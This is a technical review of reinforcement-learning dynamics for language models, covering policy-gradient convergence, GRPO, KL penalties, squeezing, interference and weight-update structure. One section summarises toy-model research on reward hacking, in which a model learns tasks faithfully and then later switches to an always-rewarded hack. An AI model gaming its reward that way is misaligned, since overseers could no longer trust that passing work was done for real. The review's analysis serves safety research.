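Policy-gradient training takes about ten times longer to learn a correct answer that starts out ten times less likely. If the correct answer's probability p starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, training takes about 10,000 steps. For most of them p barely moves, and about halfway through it is still only 0.002. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a run has failed.

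The equation is symmetric, so going from 0.5 to 0.99 also takes 108 units. If the developer then reverses the reward, the model takes another 108 units to get back to 0.5. Hennes and colleagues show the same slow recovery in a simple game where the opponent switches moves partway through. By then, the policy gradient had made the newly correct move rare, and it took a long time to make that move likely again.

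### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The classical theorem guarantees only that gradients become small. This is a weak guarantee for a softmax policy, because the factor π(y) makes the gradient tiny for any nearly deterministic policy, good or bad. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that gradient ascent still converges to the best policy. Its proof covers tasks with many states, provided that the policy has separate logits for each state, the gradients are exact, the step size is small enough, and the starting distribution gives every state some probability. It doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

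Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate, again for exact gradients. With one state, rewards between 0 and 1, and a step size of 0.4, the expected reward after t steps is within

5/(c²t)

of the maximum, where c is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point in the run. They also proved that the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. So the error cannot shrink faster than 1/t, at least for step sizes up to 1. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extended the convergence proof to any constant step size.

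The constant c makes the upper bound hard to use. If the policy starts out uniform over K outputs, c is at least 1/K, and the bound becomes 5K²/t. The bound is uninformative until it falls below 1, which takes 12.5 billion steps for a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000.

c can be lower than the best output's starting probability, because that output can become rarer during training. Mei and colleagues give an example with three outputs whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy is close to optimal after 100 steps if their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but takes more than 7,000 steps if they are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. In the slow case, the second-best output is five times as common as the best one, so its initial push is about four times as large. Once it dominates, the average reward is near 0.9, so the best output has an advantage of only 0.1, and its probability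 is very low.

With many states the delay can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state on which the policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average error down to 0.07. Here η is the step size, |S| the number of states, γ the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds even with exact gradients and a uniform start over both states and actions. It requires a discount factor above 0.96, a step size below (1 − γ)²/5 and a sufficiently large number of states.

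The states in these tasks form a chain. The best action in one state looks bad until the policy has learned what to do in later states, and by then the policy gives that action a very low probability. If a state takes T steps to learn, the state learned two places after it takes at least roughly T^1.5 steps. For example, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states learned two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion, ignoring constants. The natural gradient avoids this because its bound does not depend on the number of states.

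These are worst cases, and a pretrained language model starts far from uniform. But delayed reward is a real problem for agents. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a chain with a reward only at the end, using the action probabilities as parameters. In a chain of about 600 states, if the policy chooses the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹, so no practical number of samples would help. A developer would have to start from a better policy, begin some episodes closer to the goal, or reward intermediate progress.

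### Why the starting policy matters

When several outputs are equally good, the starting policy determines which one training favours. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that under exact softmax gradients, the probabilities of all suboptimal options go to zero, while the probability ratio between two equally good options keeps growing in favour of the one that started out more likely. The two options always have equal advantages, but each option's logit update is proportional to its advantage multiplied by π(y), so the likelier option gets the larger update.

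Suppose the correct answer in the two-answer example has two phrasings, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, and each output has its own logit. The ratio between them starts at 3 to 1 and grows to about 5 to 1 when accuracy reaches 50% and 38 to 1 when accuracy reaches 99%. An exact refit to correct outputs or the natural gradient would have kept the ratio at 3 to 1.

The options in this theorem can also be whole ways of behaving, each with its own average reward. Barzdukas and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers correctly if the prompt is labeled A and refuses if it is labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on prompts labeled A made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 40%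 to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B. The mixture equation predicts this well, but the researchers had built the model to be such a mixture.

In July 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used similar toy models to study reward hacking. In this setup, a model can attempt tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. If both start out equally likely, training with exact gradients leads the model to the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to do the tasks faithfully and later switches to the hack.

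The delay before the switch can be very long. Suppose the model starts with 19% faithful attempts, 1% hacks and 80% failures that earn nothing. In a numerical solution of the equations, faithful attempts make up 95% of outputs after about 22 units of time. The share of hacks falls to about 0.13%, and hacks don't catch up with faithful attempts until about 4,200 units. A developer could train for 20 times as long as the task took to learn and still see a faithful model that appears stable. This supports Geodesic's emphasis on the model's condition before reinforcement learning, but it also means that if the hack earns more, a good start delays the switch without preventing it. Geodesic stresses that the toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

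### How sampling can lock in the wrong answer

An exact gradient accounts for every possible output, however rare, while a sampled gradient uses only the outputs that were drawn. With sampling, chance early in training can determine which outputs are drawn later.

The effect is easiest to see with the natural gradient. Suppose the correct answer earns 1 and the wrong answer earns 0.5, and the algorithm samples one answer at a time without subtracting a baseline. The update must divide the reward by the probability of the sampled answer to match the exact gradient on average. At a step size of 1, each wrong answer then lowers the log-odds of the correct one by 0.5/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. If the first three samples are wrong, p falls from 0.20 to 0.12, 0.07 and then 0.04. It falls so fast that 59% of runs never sample the correct answer, whereas every run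 would converge to it with exact gradients.

The ordinary policy gradient is safer here. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains that the division by the probability cancels, which gives the policy gradient lower variance than the replicator-style update. In the example, a wrong answer lowers the log-odds by only 0.5p. The factor of p makes the policy gradient slow to abandon rare answers as well as slow to learn them, and fewer than 1% of runs would go 100 steps without sampling the correct answer.

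Subtracting the group's average reward helps further, because a group of identical answers then causes no update. But if a group contains a mediocre output and a bad one without the best one, the update still makes the mediocre output more likely and the best one less likely. Once nearly all outputs are mediocre, training stalls until the best one is sampled. If its probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000, that takes about 625 groups of 16.

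Geodesic's simulations used this kind of baseline. Runs from the same starting point ended with very different policies, especially with small groups and large steps. From some starting points that led to faithful behaviour under exact gradients, runs occasionally ended in the hack because they happened to sample it early, so one successful run is poor evidence that the next will succeed.

Sampling can also eliminate outputs that are equally good. In simulations from *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO drifted at random among equally correct strategies until one took over. This took a median of about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, but with batches of 64, no run had settled on one strategy after 5,000 steps. The process is the same as the loss of diversity through resampling, and larger batches slow it in the same way.

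### Prompts whose rewards hardly vary

In a network, parameters are not independent, but the slow start remains. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt the gradient of the expected reward has length at most

6Lκσ^(2/3).

L is the output length in tokens, κ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs for that prompt. If σ is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is 100 times smaller. This holds whether the rewards are uniformly good or uniformly bad.

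The bound applies to the exact gradient, so more samples don't remove the problem. Razin and colleagues confirmed this on classification tasks small enough for them to compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on examples where the initial model gave the right label almost no probability, while supervised training learned them quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/σ² and supervised training at most order ln(1/σ). The two-answer example is consistent with this result. At p = 0.001, 1/σ² is about 1,000, and the times in the table are 1,013 for reinforcement learning and 7.9 for supervised training.

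They also examined seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low rewards that hardly varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or an entropy bonus did not improve the training reward. The Adam optimiser didn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the update for the whole batch, and the affected prompts still contribute a negligible share of that update.

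A short phase of supervised training raised the final training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54. Using only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps retained 96% of the final reward. The models were small and old, and current models fail completely on fewer ordinary tasks. But developers also choose harder tasks for current models, so it is still useful to sample several outputs per prompt before training and count the prompts on which every output gets the same low reward.

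### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes where training ends. The objective is

J − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)[r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β).

Then r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimum.

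In the two-answer example, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^(1/β). Starting from p = 0.2, the optimum is p = 0.40 at β = 1, 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.9998 at β = 0.1. As with curated data, equally good outputs keep their original proportions.

The formula gives no information about speed. With a single logit, the gradient of the penalised objective is

p(1 − p)[1 − β(θ − θ_ref)].

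The bracket equals 1 at the start, so the penalty does not change the initial push. A run from p = 0.001 with β = 0.1 has its optimum at p = 0.96 but takes more than 1,000 units to reach 0.5.

Near the optimum, a penalty can speed up convergence. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, and Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus the error shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/t. But the rate depends on the lowest probability of any output during training, which is tiny when the outputs are texts.

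### GRPO's recursion for the success rate

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For a pass-fail reward and a very large group, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for an incorrect one. In the two-answer example, the expected gradient for θ becomes √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 this is 0.032 instead of 0.001, which is why the third column of the table grows more slowly than the second.

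Real groups are too small to get the full benefit of dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 outputs per prompt and p = 0.001, about 98% of groups contain no correct answer and produce no update, so the average push is only 0.004. When correct answers are much rarer than one per group, the division speeds up learning by a constant factor of about √(G − 1), where G is the group size, and the waiting time is again proportional to 1/p.

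Updates also become scarcer late in training. At p = 0.99, about 85% of groups of 16 are entirely correct. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's gradient becomes sparser during training. They attribute this to credit assignment, since every token in an output receives the same advantage whether or not it contributed to the result.

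Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens if GRPO has a KL penalty and solves each round exactly before it collects new samples. The difference between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so substituting the advantages for the rewards in π* gives

odds of success in round n = (odds under the reference model) × exp(1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε))).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Mroueh proved that every fixed point of this recursion has a higher success rate than the reference model, as long as that model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The recursion converges to a fixed point from nearby starting points if its slope there is between −1 and 1.

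With a reference success rate of 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate p rises from 0.20 to 0.75, then falls to 0.72 and 0.70 and settles at 0.68. If the reward isn't divided by its standard deviation, the optimum is 0.40. At β = 0.5, p rises to nearly 1 with this normalisation, compared with 0.65 without it. Normalising the reward has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by the reward's standard deviation, so the penalty fades as the model becomes consistent. A developer who chose β with the formula for unnormalised rewards would get much more drift than expected.

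The recursion can also oscillate. With a reference success rate of 0.001, β = 5 and ε = 0.00001, p jumps to 0.35, falls to 0.0015 and then rises to 0.14. Each round uses the previous policy's standard deviation, which is badly out of date after such a large change. Taking only a few gradient steps per round should prevent most of the oscillation.

Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some questions quickly reached 100%, some oscillated, and those that the model had never solved hardly moved. These results fit the recursion qualitatively. But at β = 0.1, the recursion predicts that any question starting at a 1% success rate will reach almost 100% in a single round. In the experiment, the average distance from the predicted fixed points shrank and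 then levelled off. The recursion is better at predicting which questions will improve than how much they will improve in a given run.

### What the 2026 convergence proofs assume

Several papers published in 2026 prove that GRPO or a close variant converges, but they make different assumptions and guarantee different things.

*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) covers Dr.GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its average update points in the direction of the true gradient, so the classical argument for smooth objectives applies, and the average squared gradient after T steps is at most of order 1/√T. This bound guarantees only an approximate stationary point.

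*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a more useful bound, on how far the policy is from the best one. The proof assumes a smooth objective and an unbiased gradient estimate. Ordinary GRPO gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the average reward, because dividing by a different standard deviation for each prompt changes the prompts' relative weights.

*VSPO* (2026) proves the fastest rate, showing that GRPO gets within ε of the best reward in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε). However, the proof treats every output as a separate option and uses an exact update that divides out the output's probability. This removes the factor that causes the long waits in the two-answer example, so the result describes something closer to the natural gradient than to GRPO on a network.

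None of these results gives a useful estimate of how long a real run will take. To estimate that, an analyst would do better to measure the success rate on each prompt and the share of groups that contain both successes and failures.

### When a run collapses onto one strategy

Some long training runs improve steadily and then suddenly lose accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li reported this in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026) for GRPO, two related algorithms, and versions with divergence penalties, on Qwen and Phi models. They argue that training concentrates on a single strategy per question until the model can no longer use the others.

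One paper defines a strategy by how outputs respond to training. The dot product of the gradients of two outputs' log-probabilities shows how much a small step that reinforces one output also reinforces the other. Two outputs belong to the same strategy if this product is positive and training on either one affects all the other outputs in nearly the same way. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

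The argument has two parts. One theorem shows that after an initial period, nearly all the probability for a question is on one strategy with high probability, as long as test accuracy stays between 0 and 1. It assumes a particular ordering of scales: the learning rate must be far smaller than the clipping range, and its inverse must lie far above the output length but far below the cube of that length. With a learning rate of one in a million, outputs of a few thousand tokens would qualify. The other theorem states that a model with accuracy P on N varied questions needs a number of usable strategies at least proportional to

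m × N^(P − γ),

where m is the smallest number of strategies available for any question at the start and γ is a small allowance for overlapping answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that training must eventually violate this requirement, and accuracy collapses.

The concentration result is plausible, since the softmax equations also favour whichever option is ahead. The claim that concentration lowers accuracy is less convincing, because a model could in principle use one reliable method per question without losing accuracy. The lower bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't determine at what point accuracy should fall.

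Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent concentration. This follows from the formula for π*, which multiplies the odds between two strategies by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their average rewards. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.01. If they succeed equally often, the penalised optimum preserves their proportions at any β.

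As a warning signal, they propose an index based on the gradient v of each output's log-probability with respect to the logits:

‖Σ v‖² / Σ ‖v‖², summing over the outputs in a group.

The index is about 1 when the outputs are unrelated and equals the group size when they all have the same gradient. In the paper's experiments, it rose above a threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed. Monitoring it takes little compute because it needs only the logits from the rollouts, but a threshold this close to 1 should be recalibrated for each model.

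The best evidence that diversity matters comes from prompting the model with different solution methods during training and adding a term that stopped any one method from getting ahead. Training remained stable where the other training methods collapsed, with gains of up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models. The prompts might also have helped by teaching the model useful solution methods, so the gains don't show that lost diversity caused the original collapses.

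## Allowing for shared parameters in neural networks

The equations for policy-gradient training gave every output its own logit, but a network computes all its logits from the same parameters. Training it on one output therefore also changes its answers to prompts outside the batch.

### How one example influences another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a first-order expression for this influence. Let z(x) be the logits for prompt x, one for each possible answer, and let M(x) be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, one training step changes the parameters by

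Δθ = −η M(x)ᵀ g,

where η is the step size. The logits for another prompt x′ then change by about M(x′)Δθ. An answer's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, so it changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over all answers, weighted by their probabilities. Writing this subtraction as a matrix S gives

Δ ln π(· | x′) ≈ −η S(x′) K(x′, x) g(x, y), with K(x′, x) = M(x′)M(x)ᵀ.

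The expression has three factors besides the step size.

- g(x, y) is the push from the training example. For imitation of answer y, it is the model's current probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at y, so it shrinks as the model learns the answer.
- K(x′, x) is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a change that moves the logits for x also moves those for x′.
- S(x′) turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and depends only on the model's current predictions for x′.

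With independent table entries, K is the identity for a prompt paired with itself and zero for two different prompts. Suppose instead that a network answers two yes-or-no prompts, saying yes 20% of the time to each, and that the kernel for the log-odds is 1 for a prompt with itself and 0.5 between the two. One training step of size 0.1 on a yes to the first prompt raises the probability of yes to 21.3% for that prompt and 20.6% for the second. If the right answer to the second prompt is no, this step makes the model worse at it.

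For longer outputs, K links contexts (a prompt plus the tokens so far), and the expression sums over the tokens in the training example. Training on one response therefore also affects other responses to the same prompt. To measure this, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked 14 kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the training answer became more likely at first, then less likely. This fits the expression, because the push g fades while the probabilities still have to sum to 1. The training answer to one question also became steadily more likely as a response to a different question. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain some of the false statements models make after fine-tuning.

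Adding up influence over many steps requires knowing how K changes. Ren and Sutherland assume only that an example's relative influence on different prompts is fairly stable. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the size of K changed a lot, but the ranking of how strongly digits affected one another was mostly stable after about 30 passes through the data. Computing K for a language model took too much computation, so for that case they tracked a lower bound inferred from changes in the model's outputs.

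### The squeezing effect

Penalising a wrong answer can make the correct one less likely, even on a single prompt with a separate logit for each answer. Lowering ln π(y) by gradient steps raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's current probability. After a penalty of strength s on answer y, the new probabilities are proportional to

π(i)e^(sπ(i)) for every other answer i, and π(y)e^(−s(1 − π(y))) for y itself.

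When training penalises an answer, most of the resulting increase in probability goes to whichever other answer was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the penalised answer always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the others always becomes more likely. How the remaining probabilities change depends on the starting probabilities.

The table splits the two-answer example's wrong answer into a common one and a rare one, and applies a penalty with s = 1.

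| Answer | Before | After penalising the rare wrong answer | After penalising the common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.0% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Common wrong | 79.0% | 87.5% | 71.6% |
| Rare wrong | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalising the rare answer removes less than one percentage point from it but costs the correct answer nearly eight.

The best evidence for squeezing in language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The pairs usually come from a fixed data set, so both responses may be unlikely under the model. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the log-probability of the preferred response eventually fell along with that of the rejected one, while the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63. Training on both responses before DPO, which made the rejected one more likely,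 weakened the effect. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT, used as a judge, chose the resulting model's answers over the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time, although the baseline had been slightly ahead before DPO.

On-policy sampling protects considerably against squeezing. In the table's example, the model produces the common wrong answer 79 times as often as the rare one, so small penalties on sampled wrong answers raise the correct answer's probability on average. A rare answer can still be penalised too often if the rollouts are stale or a small group happens to over-sample it. *SPS* (2026) also describes squeezing in reinforcement learning when a few tokens dominate the model's distribution.

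Shared parameters create a further problem, even with on-policy sampling, because penalizing wrong responses can also hold down the probability of correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight responses per mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question, they made a single GRPO update from the same starting weights and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. It hardly rose on many questions and fell on some. Without the penalties on wrong responses, the gains were often several times larger.

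The worst cases involved wrong responses that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. The penalty on a wrong response applies to every token, including sound steps that also appear in correct responses. In Deng and colleagues' theorem, the harm grows as the network's internal representations of the right and wrong responses become more similar. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends this result to models that use tools, and adds that unlikely wrong responses do more harm.

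Removing all penalties lowered average performance by 1.3% in one of Deng and colleagues' comparisons, and some correct responses gained less without penalties than with them. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens most similar to those in correct responses improved results on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### When the model supplies the examples

With a fixed data set, only the network's side of the influence expression changes during training. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the chance of drawing each example changes too. Averaged over the model's own answers, a policy-gradient step changes the logits for x′ by

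Δz(x′) ≈ η Σ K(x′, x) v(x), summing over the prompts in the batch,

where v(x) lists π(y | x)A(y) for every answer y, and A(y) is the answer's advantage. The softmax version of the replicator equation is the special case in which K links no two prompts. Plain self-training still has an average push of zero, so it leaves other prompts unchanged too.

The kernel and the sampling weights affect each other. An update through K changes the answers the model gives to x′, which changes how much x′ contributes to the next update. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, solved the smallest case. Two prompts have different correct answers, and the model has one parameter for each prompt plus a shared parameter that favours one answer on both. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, then

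dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and the equation for J₂ is the same with the labels exchanged. The last term is the interference. If the first prompt starts at 20%, the second gets worse at first whenever it starts below about 9%.

Suppose the model's success rate on the second prompt starts at 5%. In a numerical solution for on-policy training, it falls to about 0.8% while the model learns the first prompt, and takes about 155 units of time to reach 50%. It would take 25 if the prompts shared no parameters. Supervised training on the correct answers takes about 3, even with the shared parameter. Supervised training always improves the prompt that is further behind, because that prompt has a larger push on the shared parameter. In on-policy training its push is smaller, because the model rarely produces the right answer.

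Schaul and colleagues found that the long plateaus also disappeared when the model drew its answers uniformly at random instead of from its own policy, so in this problem they require both shared parameters and self-generated data. With eight prompts competing for the same parameters, on-policy runs went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. A language model has far more parameters, so its prompts may interfere much less. But an analyst who sees accuracy fall on hard prompts while it rises on easy ones should consider interference before concluding that the hard prompts are too difficult for the model.

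### The RL perceptron

Tracking every parameter of a larger network is impractical, but statistical physicists often replace a huge number of variables with a few averages. *RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for policy learning. Its "student" is a single layer of D weights w that makes yes-or-no decisions about random inputs. A fixed "teacher" with weights w* defines the right decisions, which the student never sees. The student makes T decisions in a row, then receives a reward η₁ if all are right and a penalty η₂ otherwise (both include the learning rate). The update, a simplified form of the policy gradient, adds each input to the weights with a sign given by the student's decision and a size given by the reward.

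Two numbers are enough to describe the student when D is very large:

R = w·w*/D, its overlap with the teacher, and Q = w·w/D, its squared length.

The alignment c = R/√Q is the cosine of the angle between student and teacher (the teacher's squared length is set to 1). The chance that one decision is right is P = 1 − arccos(c)/π. If t is the number of episodes divided by D, then

dR/dt = (η₁ + η₂)(1 + c)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − η₂c√(2/π),

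dQ/dt = √(2Q/π)[(η₁ + η₂)(1 + c)P^(T−1) − 2η₂] + [η₁²P^T + η₂²(1 − P^T)]/T.

These equations are closed, meaning that their right-hand sides depend only on R, Q and known constants.

Without a penalty, they reproduce the slow start of policy-gradient training. A new student gets each decision right half the time, so with T = 12 it earns a reward in 1 of 4,096 episodes. At this stage, its overlap with the teacher grows 4,096 times more slowly than it would at perfect alignment. Supervised training of the same single-layer network does not have this slow start.

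A penalty gives the student something to learn from in failed episodes, and a small one speeds up early learning. A larger penalty can trap it. If the student's length is fixed at Q = 1, the two equations reduce to

dc/dt = (η₁ + η₂)(1 − c²)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − (c/2T)[η₁²P^T + η₂²(1 − P^T)].

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher. The second is noise proportional to the average squared reward. Early in training nearly every episode fails, so a penalty adds a lot of noise and little signal. The table gives the stable solutions for T = 13 and η₁ = 1.

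| Penalty η₂ | Stable accuracy per decision | Where a new student ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 52% or 91% | 52% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

At 91% accuracy per decision, the student completes more than a quarter of its episodes, and at 52% it completes about 1 in 5,000. Patel and colleagues call the range of penalties with two stable outcomes "hybrid-hard". A student in this range could fail from one starting policy and succeed from a better one. They call the ranges on either side "easy" because each has only one outcome, though that outcome can be bad. Learning slows sharply as the penalty approaches the edge of the hybrid-hard range, which shrinks for shorter episodes and disappears when T is small enough.

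The model also predicts that the student learns faster at first but ends up less accurate if it can earn the reward with only some of its 13 decisions right. This is because the reward also reinforces the wrong decisions in a successful episode.

Patel and colleagues checked the equations against simulations with 900 weights, and the two matched closely. An exact policy gradient gave qualitatively similar results. They then tested the trade-off on two video games. In a modified version of Bossfight, agents trained with one life learned slowly but eventually outperformed agents trained with four. In Pong, agents that had to survive longer to earn a reward also learned more slowly, and some later overtook those with an easier target. The agents with the hardest target had not caught up when training ended.

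The games are a harder test than the simulations because an agent's moves affect what it sees next. In the equations, every input is random and independent of earlier decisions, so although the model covers rewards that depend on the student's choices, it doesn't cover a policy that changes which situations arise. Patel and colleagues point out that a reward for all-correct decisions resembles training language models on final answers, but they didn't test this. A one-layer network also has no internal representations to learn, so it cannot reproduce interference between a language model's features.

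### Regularities in how large models change

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked for simple patterns in how reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights. For each weight matrix, they computed the difference ΔW between its values before and after training. Like any matrix, ΔW is a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. They kept only the largest of these, scaled it up to the size of ΔW, and added it to the starting weights. Across models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered on average 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy.

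Their abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains, but their measure is a ratio of accuracies. If training raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, a reconstruction that scores 79.2% has 99% of the final accuracy but only 84% of the gain. The finding is still striking where reinforcement learning raised accuracy a lot. It also applies to each matrix separately, so the change to the whole model has many more than one dimension.

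The pattern has exceptions. Early in training, the rank-one part did slightly worse than the full update. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more components, and their weights had moved 10 to 100 times as far. Cai and colleagues also found that other large components of ΔW improved reasoning when added alone.

Cai and colleagues also report that the rank-one part evolves almost linearly. They fitted a linear relation between its direction at successive checkpoints and the model's accuracy, with an average R² of 0.914. The fit was worse for attention layers than for the other main type of layer. This fit is weak evidence on its own, because a direction has thousands of coordinates and there are far fewer checkpoints. In a stricter test, they extrapolated from early checkpoints and predicted later rank-one updates with an average error below 5%. Models built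 from these predictions kept more than 96% of the final reasoning performance with up to 2.5 times less training.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the stored weights in published models exactly unchanged, compared with 0.6–19% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this comes from rounding, since the usual 16-bit format discards very small changes. With a higher learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights did change.

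Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For any two runs, about 58% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes tended to avoid "principal" weights, those that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix.

Two interventions support the idea that the starting model determines where changes go. Zhu and colleagues rotated some layers so that the individual weights changed but the network still computed the same function. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. In another test, training only small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed full training, while training only principal weights did much worse.

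These results are compatible with Cai and colleagues' findings, because a rank-one change can alter every weight in a matrix and can point away from the original matrix's principal directions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, aiming the low-rank update at principal directions gave no clear benefit and often made training collapse at higher learning rates, contrary to a report on low-rank training that suggested it should help.

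### Explanation or description

Zhu and colleagues' theory explains the size of the weight changes better than their location. If one update changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most κ, and every direction it uses affects the outputs with curvature at least μ, then the weights move by at most about √(2κ/μ). This limits each step, but thousands of steps can add up to a large change. They also argue that updates favour directions of low curvature. Measuring curvature would have taken too much computation, so they used principal weights as a stand-in. The rotation test shows that the original weights matter, but not that curvature is the reason. Models trained with DPO had similar patterns, and DPO normally doesn't draw new responses during training, so the patterns probably don't depend on constant resampling.

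In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a gridworld where the goal was often in the top-left corner. The agent first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for that corner, and finally to go straight to the goal. Their theorem predicts that an idealised Bayesian learner progresses from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones, but it does not cover gradient descent.

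For the rank-one pattern, Cai and colleagues suggest only that update directions gradually align. The influence expression offers a partial explanation of the linear part. If the weights move little, K stays nearly constant, and successive updates can point in similar directions. GRPO's large-group push, √(p(1 − p)), is also nearly constant on prompts of medium difficulty, staying between 0.4 and 0.5 for success rates from 20% to 80%. If this explanation is right, the linear pattern should break down on prompts the model almost never solves, where the push starts near zero. The explanation doesn't show why a single component of each matrix should be enough.

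Extrapolating the weights is risky for safety purposes until a theory specifies when the pattern holds. In the earlier example with a rare reward hack, a linear extrapolation from the early checkpoints would not have shown that the hack would eventually take over.

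## Judging whether a training loop can go beyond its starting model

A model that trains on its own outputs can only reinforce what it samples. Filtering never adds an output the model does not produce, and policy-gradient training is slow when successes are rare. Judging whether the loop could reach new abilities therefore requires knowing the model's coverage, which is how much probability it already puts on the outputs a better policy would use.

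### Carrying an error estimate from one policy to another

Suppose a developer measures some error e(y) on outputs from a policy μ and wants to know how large it could be under another policy π. If the error is never negative,

E_π[e] = Σ μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × e(y) ≤ C × E_μ[e], where C is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y).

With a fixed distribution, C is 1 and the measured error carries over unchanged. When the model produces the data, the distribution can shift, and C limits the factor by which the error can grow. Suppose a reward model misjudges 1% of the outputs in the two-answer example, and training then raises p from 0.2 to 0.9. Correct answers become 4.5 times as common and incorrect ones rarer, so C is 4.5 and the reward model now misjudges at most 4.5% of outputs. Adding the original 1% error to the 70% of probability that moved would give a limit of 71%, which is too high to be useful.

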